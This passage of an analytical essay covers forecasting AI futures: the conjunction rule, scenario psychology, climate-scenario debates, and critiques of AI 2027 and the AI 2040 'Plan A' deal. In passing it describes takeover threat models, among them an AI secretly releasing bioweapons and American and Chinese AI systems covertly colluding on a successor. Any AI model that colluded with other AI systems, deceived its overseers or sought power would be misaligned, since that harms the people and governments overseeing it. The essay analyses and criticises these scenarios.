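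As a made-up example of such an equilibrium, suppose two states each get a benefit of 5 a year while both fund good public services. If one cuts its services to pay for weapons, it gets 8 that year and the other gets 1. Once both have cut, each gets 3 a year. The state that cuts first gains 3 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so by the end of the third year it is worse off than if it had kept funding services. Both therefore do better by continuing to fund them. But if one year's lead is enough to defeat the other side for good, the state that cuts first avoids the later losses and the equilibrium breaks down. Very unequal growth rates make such a decisive lead more likely, so agreements are hardest to keep when selection works fastest. Cheating is also harder to spot when there are more competitors.

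A single dominant power could stop the competition without an agreement. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve, such as limiting how fast any group grows. He notes that it could be good, bad or neutral. It would have no foreign rival to fear, so if Duvenaud is right about where democracy came from, it would have one less reason to treat its people well.

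Competition can also end through lock-in, when a state of society becomes very hard to change. Jedlička uses the history of railways to show that the winner needn't be the best option. Britain settled a long fight over the width of its tracks with an Act of Parliament in 1846, and the United States converged on one width largely because the Union won the Civil War. An analyst in 1840 could have predicted that each country would eventually want a standard width, because changing trains at every boundary is expensive. But predicting which width the United States would adopt would have required knowing about a war twenty years away. Similarly, we may be able to predict from the forces at work that AI will concentrate power, but not who will have it or what they will do with it.

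### Directions without dates

Other speakers at the July 2025 workshop discussed where wealth would concentrate, which AI capabilities help citizens against states, and how people and language models might copy each other until some beliefs become fixed. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Duvenaud said nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He worried that the event would give the impression that experts had the problem under control. Duvenaud co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, so he is hardly neutral, and the lack of a convincing hopeful scenario doesn't prove that none exists.

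The organisers scheduled a second workshop, on culture, economics and governance, for December 2025 in San Diego. The May 2026 meeting returned to the first workshop's theme, civilizational equilibria.

Duvenaud also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. Most of this literature lacks them, but Drago is an exception. He thought AGI was more than 90 per cent likely within twenty years, and that society would be locked into the outcome one to five years after AI that beats humans at most economic activity became widely available. Both forecasts could turn out to be wrong, which makes his version more useful than one with no dates. But he derived neither figure from the comparison with oil states, so a missed date would be little evidence against that comparison.

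The missing rates are a bigger problem than the missing dates, because a government could have five years or five hundred to respond, depending on growth advantages that almost nobody estimates. Researchers have begun to measure some related effects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real use of AI assistants, such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. It treats deferring to AI as harmless unless it leads to effects like these. These are effects on individuals, though, and a person could show none of them even as her government stopped needing her.

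Gradual disempowerment is especially hard to refute because it is compatible with peace and prosperity. If people in 2045 still vote and receive generous payments, a proponent can say that their influence is only formal. The intelligence curse is easier to test, since it concerns what governments do when their revenue stops depending on people's work. If taxes on wages fell from half of public revenue to a tenth in several countries, and those countries kept paying for good schools and hospitals for another thirty years, that would be strong evidence against it. But on Drago's timetable, the outcome would be settled at least twenty-five years before that evidence was available.

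## What does added detail do to probability and to belief?

Drago's dates made his argument easier to test, but they also gave it more ways to be wrong. Every president, month and treaty added to a scenario has the same two effects. Added detail can therefore make a scenario less probable, even though readers tend to find it more believable.

### What each extra claim costs

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that AI replaces most office workers by 2035. If it does, there is a 30 per cent chance that Congress passes a dividend for them within a year. The chance of both is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. For any two claims A and B,

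P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The probability that claims A and B are both true is P(A) × P(B | A). Since P(B | A) can't exceed 1, the product can't exceed P(A). This is the conjunction rule. Adding a claim to a story therefore lowers the story's probability, unless the claim was certain to follow from the rest, in which case the probability stays the same.

Small reductions in probability compound quickly. If a story has 20 independent steps and each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. It would be about 82 per cent if each step had a 99 per cent chance, and about one in a million at 50 per cent.

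The story in which all 20 likely steps happen is still the most probable single history. But the chance that exactly two steps, any two, fail to happen is about 29 per cent. A scenario that follows the author's best guess at every step will therefore usually contain fewer surprises than real events do.

The figure of 12 per cent is correct only if the steps are independent, and the steps in a scenario about AI rarely are. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI progress stays fast, and that each step has a 98 per cent chance if it does and a 58 per cent chance if it stalls. Each step still has a 90 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all 20 happen is now about 53 per cent, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Forecasters can allow for this by estimating the chance of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and then multiplying the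 estimates.

An outcome can also be likely even when every scenario that leads to it is unlikely. Suppose people could lose political influence to AI in ten ways, each with a 5 per cent chance, and only one of them can happen. A scenario about any one of them is 95 per cent likely to be wrong, but the chance that people lose influence somehow is 50 per cent. If the ten ways were independent, so that several could happen together, the chance would be about 40 per cent.

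It matters whether a critic is disputing the exact story or the class of futures it stands for. A scenario might have three central claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones hold, and 17 other details, each with an independent 50 per cent chance. The chance that all three central claims are true is about 51 per cent, but the chance that the whole story is true is about one in 256,000. Getting the president's name wrong would make the exact story false, but it would matter to the class only if the central claims depended on who was president.

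Readers can't easily tell which details matter in this way. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay from the group behind *AI 2027*, concedes that a scenario doesn't show which parts its conclusion depends on or which parts its authors are confident about. Debates can then get stuck on minor points.

### Why a cause makes an event easier to believe

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people follow the conjunction rule when they judge stories about the future. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about events that might happen in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Half of each group judged an outcome alone, and the other half judged the same outcome together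 with a possible cause.

| Who judged | Outcome | Average estimate, outcome alone | Added cause | Average estimate, outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
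| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

Half of the forecasters estimated the probability of an invasion followed by a suspension of relations, and the other half estimated the probability of a suspension for any reason. The first group's estimate was more than three times as high. Since each forecaster saw only one version, no individual broke the rule that two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Perhaps the invasion was a real possibility that the second group hadn't considered. In that case, they underestimated the chance of a suspension, and a scenario would have helped them.

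This explanation works less well for another experiment, in which the same people compared both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men. Asked which was more probable, 58 per cent chose "has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55" over "has had one or more heart attacks". When the age belonged to a different man, Mr G., and so could no longer help to explain the heart attack, only 29 per cent made the equivalent mistake.

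A motive can have the same effect as a cause. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above drug addiction. Other students read that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50 per cent ranked this above drug addiction. In problems like this one, adding a motive tended to make an act seem more likely if the motive explained the act well, was fairly likely in itself and didn't come to mind unprompted.

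Good scenario writers look for links of this kind. Kokotajlo's lie detector makes a treaty between rival presidents easier to believe in, because each could check that the other was keeping to it. Someone who had thought such a treaty impossible because nobody could verify it would be right to raise her estimate of its probability. But she would also have to accept that a treaty by any route is at least as likely as a treaty with lie detectors.

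Imagining an outcome can make people think it more likely, even if they aren't asked to explain it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, before the American presidential election of 1976, 97 students imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Asking students to explain the result as well made no difference. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Neither experiment shows how long the effect lasts.

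Changing the question can prevent many of these errors. In another version of the heart-attack problem, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The error rate fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25 per cent when the question was about 100 men rather than percentages, and to 11 per cent with both changes. Someone reading a scenario could similarly picture 100 possible futures, count those in which the government takes over an AI company, and then count how many of those also contain a treaty with China.

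### Do scenarios improve forecasts?

Imagining one future makes it seem more likely, so imagining several might correct this bias. Consultants sell businesses this idea as a cure for overconfidence, according to *Mind Wide Open*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the idea on experts in political forecasting and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes usually forecast better.

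In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise from around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, in which experts estimated how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for the basic question added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the possible outcomes into detailed stories with different election results, referendum votes, economic conditions and levels of acrimony. The probabilities for these stories added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes.

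Rescaling inflated probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent doesn't remove the inflation. Suppose an expert starts with a 20 per cent chance that Canada breaks up and an 80 per cent chance that it doesn't. She then considers four ways it could break up, finds each fairly convincing and gives each 15 per cent. With the 80 per cent for no break-up, her total is now 140 per cent. Dividing everything by 1.4 brings the total to 100 per cent, but the chance of a break-up is now 43 per cent, more than double her first estimate, although she has learned nothing new about Canada.

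Foxes' forecasts fell to the accuracy of hedgehogs' after such an exercise, even with the adjustment. LeCompte, in his review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, calls the evidence for this loss of accuracy limited. He also reports that probability estimates rose more when a story was more detailed, when it described change rather than continuity, and when the person imagining it was an expert in the subject. These conditions may apply to AI scenarios, which describe change in detail and have specialists among their keenest readers.

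Tetlock did find one benefit to imagining how history could have gone differently, which is that it partly corrected people's memories of their own forecasts. People who know how events turned out often remember their forecasts as closer to the truth than they were.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised experiment with a more favourable result. In the first year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, the researchers assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more.

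The gains from scenario training were small. Mellers and colleagues used the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions earns 0.5. Among people working alone, the average score in the first week of a question was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, the averages were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36. The scenario course also taught people not to predict too much change and not to let their probabilities add up to more than 1, both mistakes Tetlock had seen. These warnings might explain the whole improvement. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so the results also provide little evidence about forecasts for decades ahead.

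The forecasts inside scenarios have been tested less. For *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019) asked 40 students in Turkey in December 2015 to imagine that their government had banned Syrian refugees from entering. The students wrote 135 scenarios about the following six months. Turkey made such a decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could check the forecasts. The students' first scenarios contained 176 forecasts, of which 44 per cent came true. Nobody made forecasts without writing scenarios, so we can't tell whether the scenarios helped. But the researchers rated 98.5 per cent of the scenarios as highly coherent, which confirms that coherence is a poor guide to accuracy.

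Adding contrasting scenarios can make judgement worse too. *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* describes an experiment where some people forecast demand for a product from past figures alone, while others also read scenarios. According to the paper's full title, reading the scenarios could harm both the forecasts and the production decisions. Wicke and colleagues cite related work in which a second scenario pushed people's forecasts too far in the opposite direction.

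### When a list of steps makes an outcome look too unlikely

Breaking an outcome into steps can lead a forecaster to underestimate its probability. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each. Trump won the nomination the following year.

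One result can't prove that the 2 per cent estimate was wrong. But a candidate who has survived five stages probably has strengths that weren't obvious at the start, so he should have a better chance at the sixth. If Trump's chances at the six stages had been 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 per cent, his overall chance would have been about 14 per cent.

Caution about individual steps has a similar effect. Giving 90 per cent to a step that really has a 99 per cent chance is a modest mistake, but a forecaster who does this for 20 steps in a row will put the outcome at 12 per cent when it should be 82. A list of steps can also leave out shortcuts. For example, a forecaster might assume that AI can't transform the economy until robots are cheap, and so miss a future in which software alone changes most of it.

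Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. He had earlier warned about the persuasive power of detail in *Burdensome Details*, where he imagines futurists inventing detailed histories and people accepting a large package of unsupported claims because a few central ones sound strong. The two warnings are compatible, because people may overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they read it as a story and notice how well each event leads to the next, but underestimate it when they treat the same events as a list of hurdles and look for ways to fail at each one.

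This lets both sides of an argument about AI reach the answer they prefer. A sceptic can name ten things that must all happen before AI transforms society, give each a 70 per cent chance and multiply them to get 3 per cent. A believer can name ten separate routes to the same result, give each a 5 per cent chance and add them to get 50 per cent. Working out both figures is a useful check, because a gap that large means at least one of the lists is badly wrong.

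Mellers and colleagues include splitting a question into steps among the promising ways to improve people's estimates. It works best when forecasters estimate the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and also look for routes to the outcome that avoid some of the steps.

### The dispute among climate researchers

Climate researchers argued over whether scenarios should come with probabilities long before AI forecasters did. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, based on four storylines about population, economies and technology. It gave none of the scenarios a probability. Its 2001 assessment used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius by the end of the century.

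The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that governments couldn't plan with a range like that unless they knew how likely its different parts were. A coastal city would spend very different amounts depending on whether 5.8 degrees was a remote possibility or as likely as 2. He argued that if the experts gave no probabilities, people who knew less would make up their own.

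Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that year. They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can derive probabilities from repeated measurements, but that there is only one future society, and its emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet. In their view, assigning probabilities to these choices would present expert opinion as measurement and hide how little anyone knows.

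In a 2008 article in *Climatic Change*, Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that detailed storylines make people overconfident, because readers find the described futures easy to imagine and overlook other ways of reaching the same level of emissions. They preferred simpler methods that directly estimate how likely different levels of emissions are.

Morgan and Keith's approach removes part of the disagreement by giving a probability for emissions above a certain level, which covers every storyline that leads there, including those nobody has written. A probability for one exact storyline is of little use because it is bound to be close to zero. Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that a probability for emissions would partly be a guess about politics. But a city that builds a sea wall of a particular height has already acted on such a guess, and stating the guess would at least let others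 argue with it.

Schneider's worry also applies to AI scenarios. The British Government Office for Science gave no probabilities for its five futures for 2030. A reader who treats them as equally likely would give each one 20 per cent. Two of the five assume that AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030, so she would put the chance of that at 40 per cent.

### One branch of a tree

In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Sun asked Kokotajlo whether a long series of predictions creates an illusion of certainty and leads people to focus on the wrong problems. Kokotajlo agreed that it could. He told her that the probability of "literally this scenario happening" was extremely small and that *AI 2027* was one branch of a tree of possible futures. He still expected actual events to resemble it in many ways. His team had started the tree with the scenario's two endings and was working on two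 more branches.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses *AI 2027* because multiplying the probabilities of its steps gives a tiny number. *AI 2027* never claimed that every detail would come true, and the probability of the exact scenario tells us almost nothing about the chance of a race to superintelligence. An equally detailed story in which AI progress slows down would be just as improbable.

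But Kokotajlo's reply doesn't establish how likely the broader class of futures is, or which futures belong to it. If AI automated AI research in 2034, under international regulation and with no race against China, he and a critic could disagree about whether the automation alone made that future similar enough to count. They could settle this only if he had said in advance which similarities mattered. The team's published forecasts partly do so for technology, but not for politics, where many of the story's turning points lie.

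The disclaimer also might not change how readers feel about the story. Carroll's students knew they were only imagining an election result, but imagining it still affected their predictions. None of these experiments tested whether a warning helps, and no one knows how much *AI 2027* changed its readers' estimates. AI Futures Project admits that writing a scenario in painstaking detail may also lead its writers to overestimate how likely it is, and calls fixating on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the method. It recommends outside reviewers and a wider range of scenarios.

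More scenarios would help readers who have pictured only one future. But Tetlock's experts considered many branches, and the probabilities they assigned added up to far more than 1. The two endings of *AI 2027* also share the same history until late in the story, so they offer little to someone who doubts the earlier part. A scenario in which progress stalls in 2026 would help that reader more than a third ending.

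Giving probabilities at the forks would address both problems, although AI Futures Project points out that it is awkward to interrupt a story to say that the government has a 38 per cent chance of nationalising AGI. Writers could instead put that number in a footnote, along with the chance of reaching the fork. The probabilities of the branches at each fork, including one for futures that nobody has written, would then have to add up to 100 per cent.

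## How can a scenario be tested against the forces it assumes?

A probability at each fork shows how confident the writers of a scenario are, but not whether they have good reason to be. To judge that, readers have to compare the story with the incentives, prices and technical limits that supposedly drive it. Critics of recent AI scenarios have done this piecemeal, and their checks fit together into a procedure:

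1. List the load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would change the main conclusion.
2. Check that the numbers follow from the evidence and agree with each other.
3. Check that every government and company has a reason to do what the story needs.
4. Give each new technology to everyone who would plausibly have it, and see whether events still turn out the same way.
5. Check that the final state of affairs would last.
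6. Turn whatever people still dispute into forecasting questions with dates.

### The deal in *AI 2040*

Plan A, the recommendation in *AI 2040*, is a good test case because critics have attacked almost every part of it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and companies build it in 2040 instead of 2030.

Kokotajlo described the plan's four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Under the plan, governments first buy time by preventing AI systems from rapidly improving themselves. Second, companies publish nearly everything about how they train AI, but keep customers' conversations private, a policy called total research transparency. Third, other companies and countries can then catch up, so nobody has a monopoly. Fourth, progress has to be reversible, so if the deal collapses,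 governments destroy the data centres that companies have built since it began. To make this threat credible, China puts data centres in Canada and the United States puts some in Mongolia, within reach of the other side. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction, where "compute" means computing power.

In one scenario, AI matches the top human experts in every field in the mid-2030s, and governments hold it at that level for several years. Even so, the economy nearly doubles every year, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and everyone receives a citizens' dividend.

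In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the alternatives discussed in the scenario. The United States could sabotage its rivals (Plan B), spend its lead on safety (Plan C), race ahead (Plan D) or shut down AI development (Plan S).

### Which assumptions does the conclusion depend on?

The quickest way to find out whether a scenario depends on an assumption is to suppose the assumption false. If superintelligence were impossible before 2050, there would be little reason for an agreement as disruptive as Plan A. Mowshowitz, who wants people to take Plan A seriously, says that carrying it out in that case would be a very large mistake.

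The ten-year delay also makes sense only if alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, is hard but can be solved in that time. Companies wouldn't need the delay if they could solve alignment in three months, and if ten years weren't enough, people would end up handing power to AI that they still couldn't trust. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed might manage in a few years. The plan therefore depends on first making AI trustworthy at the expert level. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and would rather shut development down.

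Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that superintelligence would be a single entity with drives of its own. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which quotes and answers nine of his objections, says that the plan's story contains many AI systems with many different goals. If Krier is right that AI need not have drives, there is less danger of AI seizing power. But Plan A is also meant to prevent a few companies or officials from controlling all the AI, and his point doesn't reduce that danger.

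Whether an assumption is essential can depend on which conclusion a reader has in mind. The case for slowing AI down doesn't need growth of 80 per cent a year, but the picture of a rich society living on dividends would change completely without it. One of the plan's authors told a reader that total research transparency isn't essential either, and that a weaker version would also work. A weaker version may be enough for the delay, but if companies could keep their methods secret, the story would need another explanation of how dozens of competitors catch up.

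Plan A's most important assumption is about American politics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the story gives the United States extra foresight and has it make only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan as it was being written, calls this approach "selective optimism". In Mowshowitz's summary, Ngo argues that readers can't tell which parts of the story are goals and which are there for realism. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

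Labeling the assumptions in a supplement doesn't make them harmless. Assuming that governments adopt the plan is reasonable if the aim is to find out what would happen next. But in this story the good choices continue for eleven years after the deal. Those years are meant as a prediction, so they should include the mistakes an American government would probably make.

### Do the numbers hold together?

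*AI 2027* came with a mathematical model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers, and it shows how much a hidden assumption can do. The model used a measure called the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. It started at 15 minutes. The forecasters gave about 40 per cent weight to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to

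4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Suppose AI counts as a superhuman programmer once it can do tasks of 250 hours, or about six weeks of work. Starting from 15 minutes, it needs ten doublings, which take 45 × (1 − 0.9^10) = 29 months. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it would have needed 46 doublings, but these would have taken under 45 months. So AI that could do almost nothing in 2025 would have become a superhuman programmer only 15 months later than the real AI, which started at 15 minutes.

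A computational physicist who worked through the code in 2025 pointed this out, along with several other problems. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 measurements then available. Both fitted about equally well, so the data gave no basis for choosing between them, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a few months. The model also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Run backwards, that part implied that research had become more than 50 per cent faster since 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the gain at 3 to 30 per cent.

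Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, accepted some of the criticism. He agreed to drop one argument for the accelerating curve and agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's output. A revised version of the model treated the 10 per cent as uncertain. The forecasters had always preferred a second, more elaborate method, but it used the same kind of curve for part of the period, and its starting date came from their judgement rather than the fitted data.

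These errors weaken the case for 2027, but they don't show that AI will progress slowly. They also hardly affect the story's argument about competition, since companies that would race in 2027 would presumably also race in 2032. But the date does matter for how the race ends, because governments and defenders would have five more years to prepare.

*AI 2040* also has a problem with dates. In the story, a deal signed in 2029 has to prevent the full automation of AI research, which would otherwise have come in 2030. But Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation is the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that it would happen before the deal was signed.

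The scenario's growth figures are consistent with each other. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, American output grows by a bit over 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039. Growth of 80 per cent a year for seven years multiplies output by about 61. A footnote in *AI 2040* says the world economy grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70 per cent a year. The reviewer expects 30 to 60 per cent a year, which would multiply output by between 6 and 27 in seven years. That would still be far faster than any large economy has ever grown for so long.

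Krier objects that the economic model moves much too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal and part of how firms work, and then to robots that build more robots. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that he doesn't engage with its authors' lengthy arguments for fast growth. One author suspects that the real disagreement is about capability, because AI that could run the whole supply chain for chips and robots would make very fast growth hard to avoid.

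That condition is very uncertain, and the two sides could make progress by examining it. A few tasks that machines can't do could hold back output, as in Korinek and Suh's models. Delays in getting permits, opening mines or building power lines could do the same. Someone who expects extreme growth should be able to say which of these delays would disappear, and when.

On other economic points the two sides partly misunderstood each other. Krier says the plan treats all profits as going to the AI companies, assumes its own rules would barely reduce those profits, and amounts to nationalisation. The authors answer that chip and robot makers would profit too, that transparency would cut the AI companies' profits sharply, and that the companies would stay private. The last reply doesn't settle much, because a company can have private owners while governments decide how much computing power it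 uses and make it publish its research. Whether that counts as "de facto" nationalisation depends mostly on how the word is defined.

### Would everyone have a reason to play their part?

Both superpowers might fear uncontrolled AI and still be unable to agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan confuses a shared interest with a bargain each side would want to keep. The plan would give China access to American methods and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

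A made-up example shows when he would be right. Suppose a future with safe superintelligence is worth 100, and each country cares only about its own share. If they race, there's a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and otherwise the United States gets 80 and China gets 20. Racing is therefore worth 40 to the United States and 10 to China on average. Now suppose a deal cuts the risk to 15 per cent, which is roughly Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. The United States gains from any deal that gives it more than 47 per cent of the total, and China from any that gives it more than 12 per cent, so both would gain from an even split.

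But suppose both governments think racing carries only a 10 per cent risk, and each expects to win 70 per cent of the gains. If the total gains are 100, racing looks worth 63 to each. Even a risk-free deal has only 100 to share, so it can't give both of them 63. A deal could satisfy both only if they thought racing was much riskier, or if at least one was less confident of winning.

The authors expect both conditions to arrive with time. They tell Krier that the present situation is terrible for China, and that its leaders will realise this as AI improves and the United States stays ahead. Friedman answers this kind of argument by saying that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that the Party controls. China also has less reason to sign if it expects to close the gap by itself, although the United States then has more.

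A bargain that suits both sides in 2029 might no longer suit them in 2034. Under Plan A, Chinese companies catch up, so the United States loses leverage every year. Friedman points out that inspectors can catch a government breaking its promises but can't give it a reason to go on keeping them.

Kokotajlo cites the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War as a precedent. The two countries went from hostility to constant coordination even while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. The example shows that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other. However, Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union, so neither ally had to be persuaded that the danger was real, and the alliance broke down soon after they won.

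Even willing governments may be unable to carry out the plan. In the United States, companies own the data centres, Congress controls federal spending and courts can block the president. China can direct firms and build quickly but is poorly suited to independent audits and public disclosure. Friedman says the story gives each country the strengths of both. He also reports that the plan requires declarations covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while the project's own assessment lists core work on verification as not started or not on track.

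Kokotajlo argues that verification is feasible because about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. He also estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If he's right, countries could afford verification, but a government could still refuse to let inspectors install the hardware. Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries that matter to the chip industry would also have their own demands.

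### Who else would have the new technology?

A scenario can go wrong by giving a new technology to one actor and forgetting everyone else. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this objection to the ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. The leading AI acquires godlike powers while other people's defences stay much as they are today, even though cures for cancer and ageing exist by 2029 in the same scenario. Buterin expects AI to take longer, but he doesn't dispute the scenario's dates in the essay.

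In mid-2030, the AI in that ending secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities and triggers them. Buterin lists defences that people are already developing. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that detect infection immediately might cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold. Someone with measles infects about 15 others on average in a population without immunity. With these defences, that number would fall to about 0.8 and outbreaks would die out.

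The multiplication assumes that nearly everyone has these defences. If they covered only half the occasions on which measles could spread, one case would still lead to about eight more. Buterin admits that such measures would be hard to introduce quickly today. But he thinks that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps, filters and sensors in buildings.

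He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers with good AI could find their own bugs before releasing a program, and a person facing a brilliant manipulator could have an AI adviser only slightly less brilliant. The defences wouldn't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if there was a high chance of the attack partly failing.

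Buterin's defences require some of the powerful AI to be on the defenders' side. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems secretly cooperate and agree on a joint successor, so the second-strongest AI isn't available to protect anyone. Buterin partly recognises the problem, since he says his defences would fail if the leading AI controlled every police force, could hack all the others or dominated what people read. His objection shows that the ending depends on how widely people have trustworthy AI, which the story could have varied, though it doesn't prove that humanity would survive.

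The same check raises a different worry about *AI 2040*, because governments would also get new tools. Plan A includes network taps, devices that let inspectors see what happens inside data centres. Krier argues that the system would detect countries cheating on the deal but wouldn't stop governments abusing it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already look inside data centres and use the Defense Production Act or export controls against a company. It argues that the taps would reduce that government's advantage by letting the public and other countries see what the government sees.

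One reader of that reply pointed out that a government that exercises such powers today uses up political capital and might lose in court. This difference is important because a president who has to order a company to hand over data can meet resistance each time, but a tap already in place needs no new order. The plan would also have regulators explain their decisions in public, which Krier doubts China would do.

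It is also uncertain how much outsiders could see. The authors favour publishing code and training methods over publishing the finished models, because code is easier to audit and criminals could more easily misuse a finished model. Another reader said he would rather have the model, since researchers have more techniques for studying it. One of the authors then conceded that most of the training data would be in a closed database that only AI systems could fully audit. The public would therefore have to rely on AI to report what was in the data, even under "total" transparency.

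### Would the deal last?

According to Friedman, the project's own analysis gives the deal a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is constant, that's about 6.3 per cent a year. A deal signed in 2029 would then have a 49 per cent chance of remaining intact until 2040 and a 25 per cent chance of remaining intact until 2050. Rodriguez and Cox note that Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, but at that rate each extra decade would roughly halve the chance that the deal was still intact.

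Friedman also reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of occurring. This figure should stay separate from the 52 per cent chance of survival, because Friedman doesn't say what the authors meant by "occurring". If they meant that governments adopt the deal, the two figures can be multiplied, giving a chance of about 1.6 to 8 per cent that governments adopt it and it lasts ten years. If they meant that events go roughly as the story describes, the 3 to 15 per cent already includes survival, and multiplying would count the risk of collapse twice. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it", a broader event that should have a higher probability.

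Kokotajlo's 15 per cent chance of catastrophe under Plan A raises a similar problem. If it covers deals that fail as well as deals that last, the chance of catastrophe after a failure is at most 0.15/0.48, or 31 per cent, even if every catastrophe follows a failure. Yet Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. For these figures to fit, a failed deal would have to be considerably safer than the present race. That could be true if "seriously impaired" deals still did a lot of good, or if the extra years led to better safety methods. Otherwise, the 15 per cent must apply only to deals that survive.

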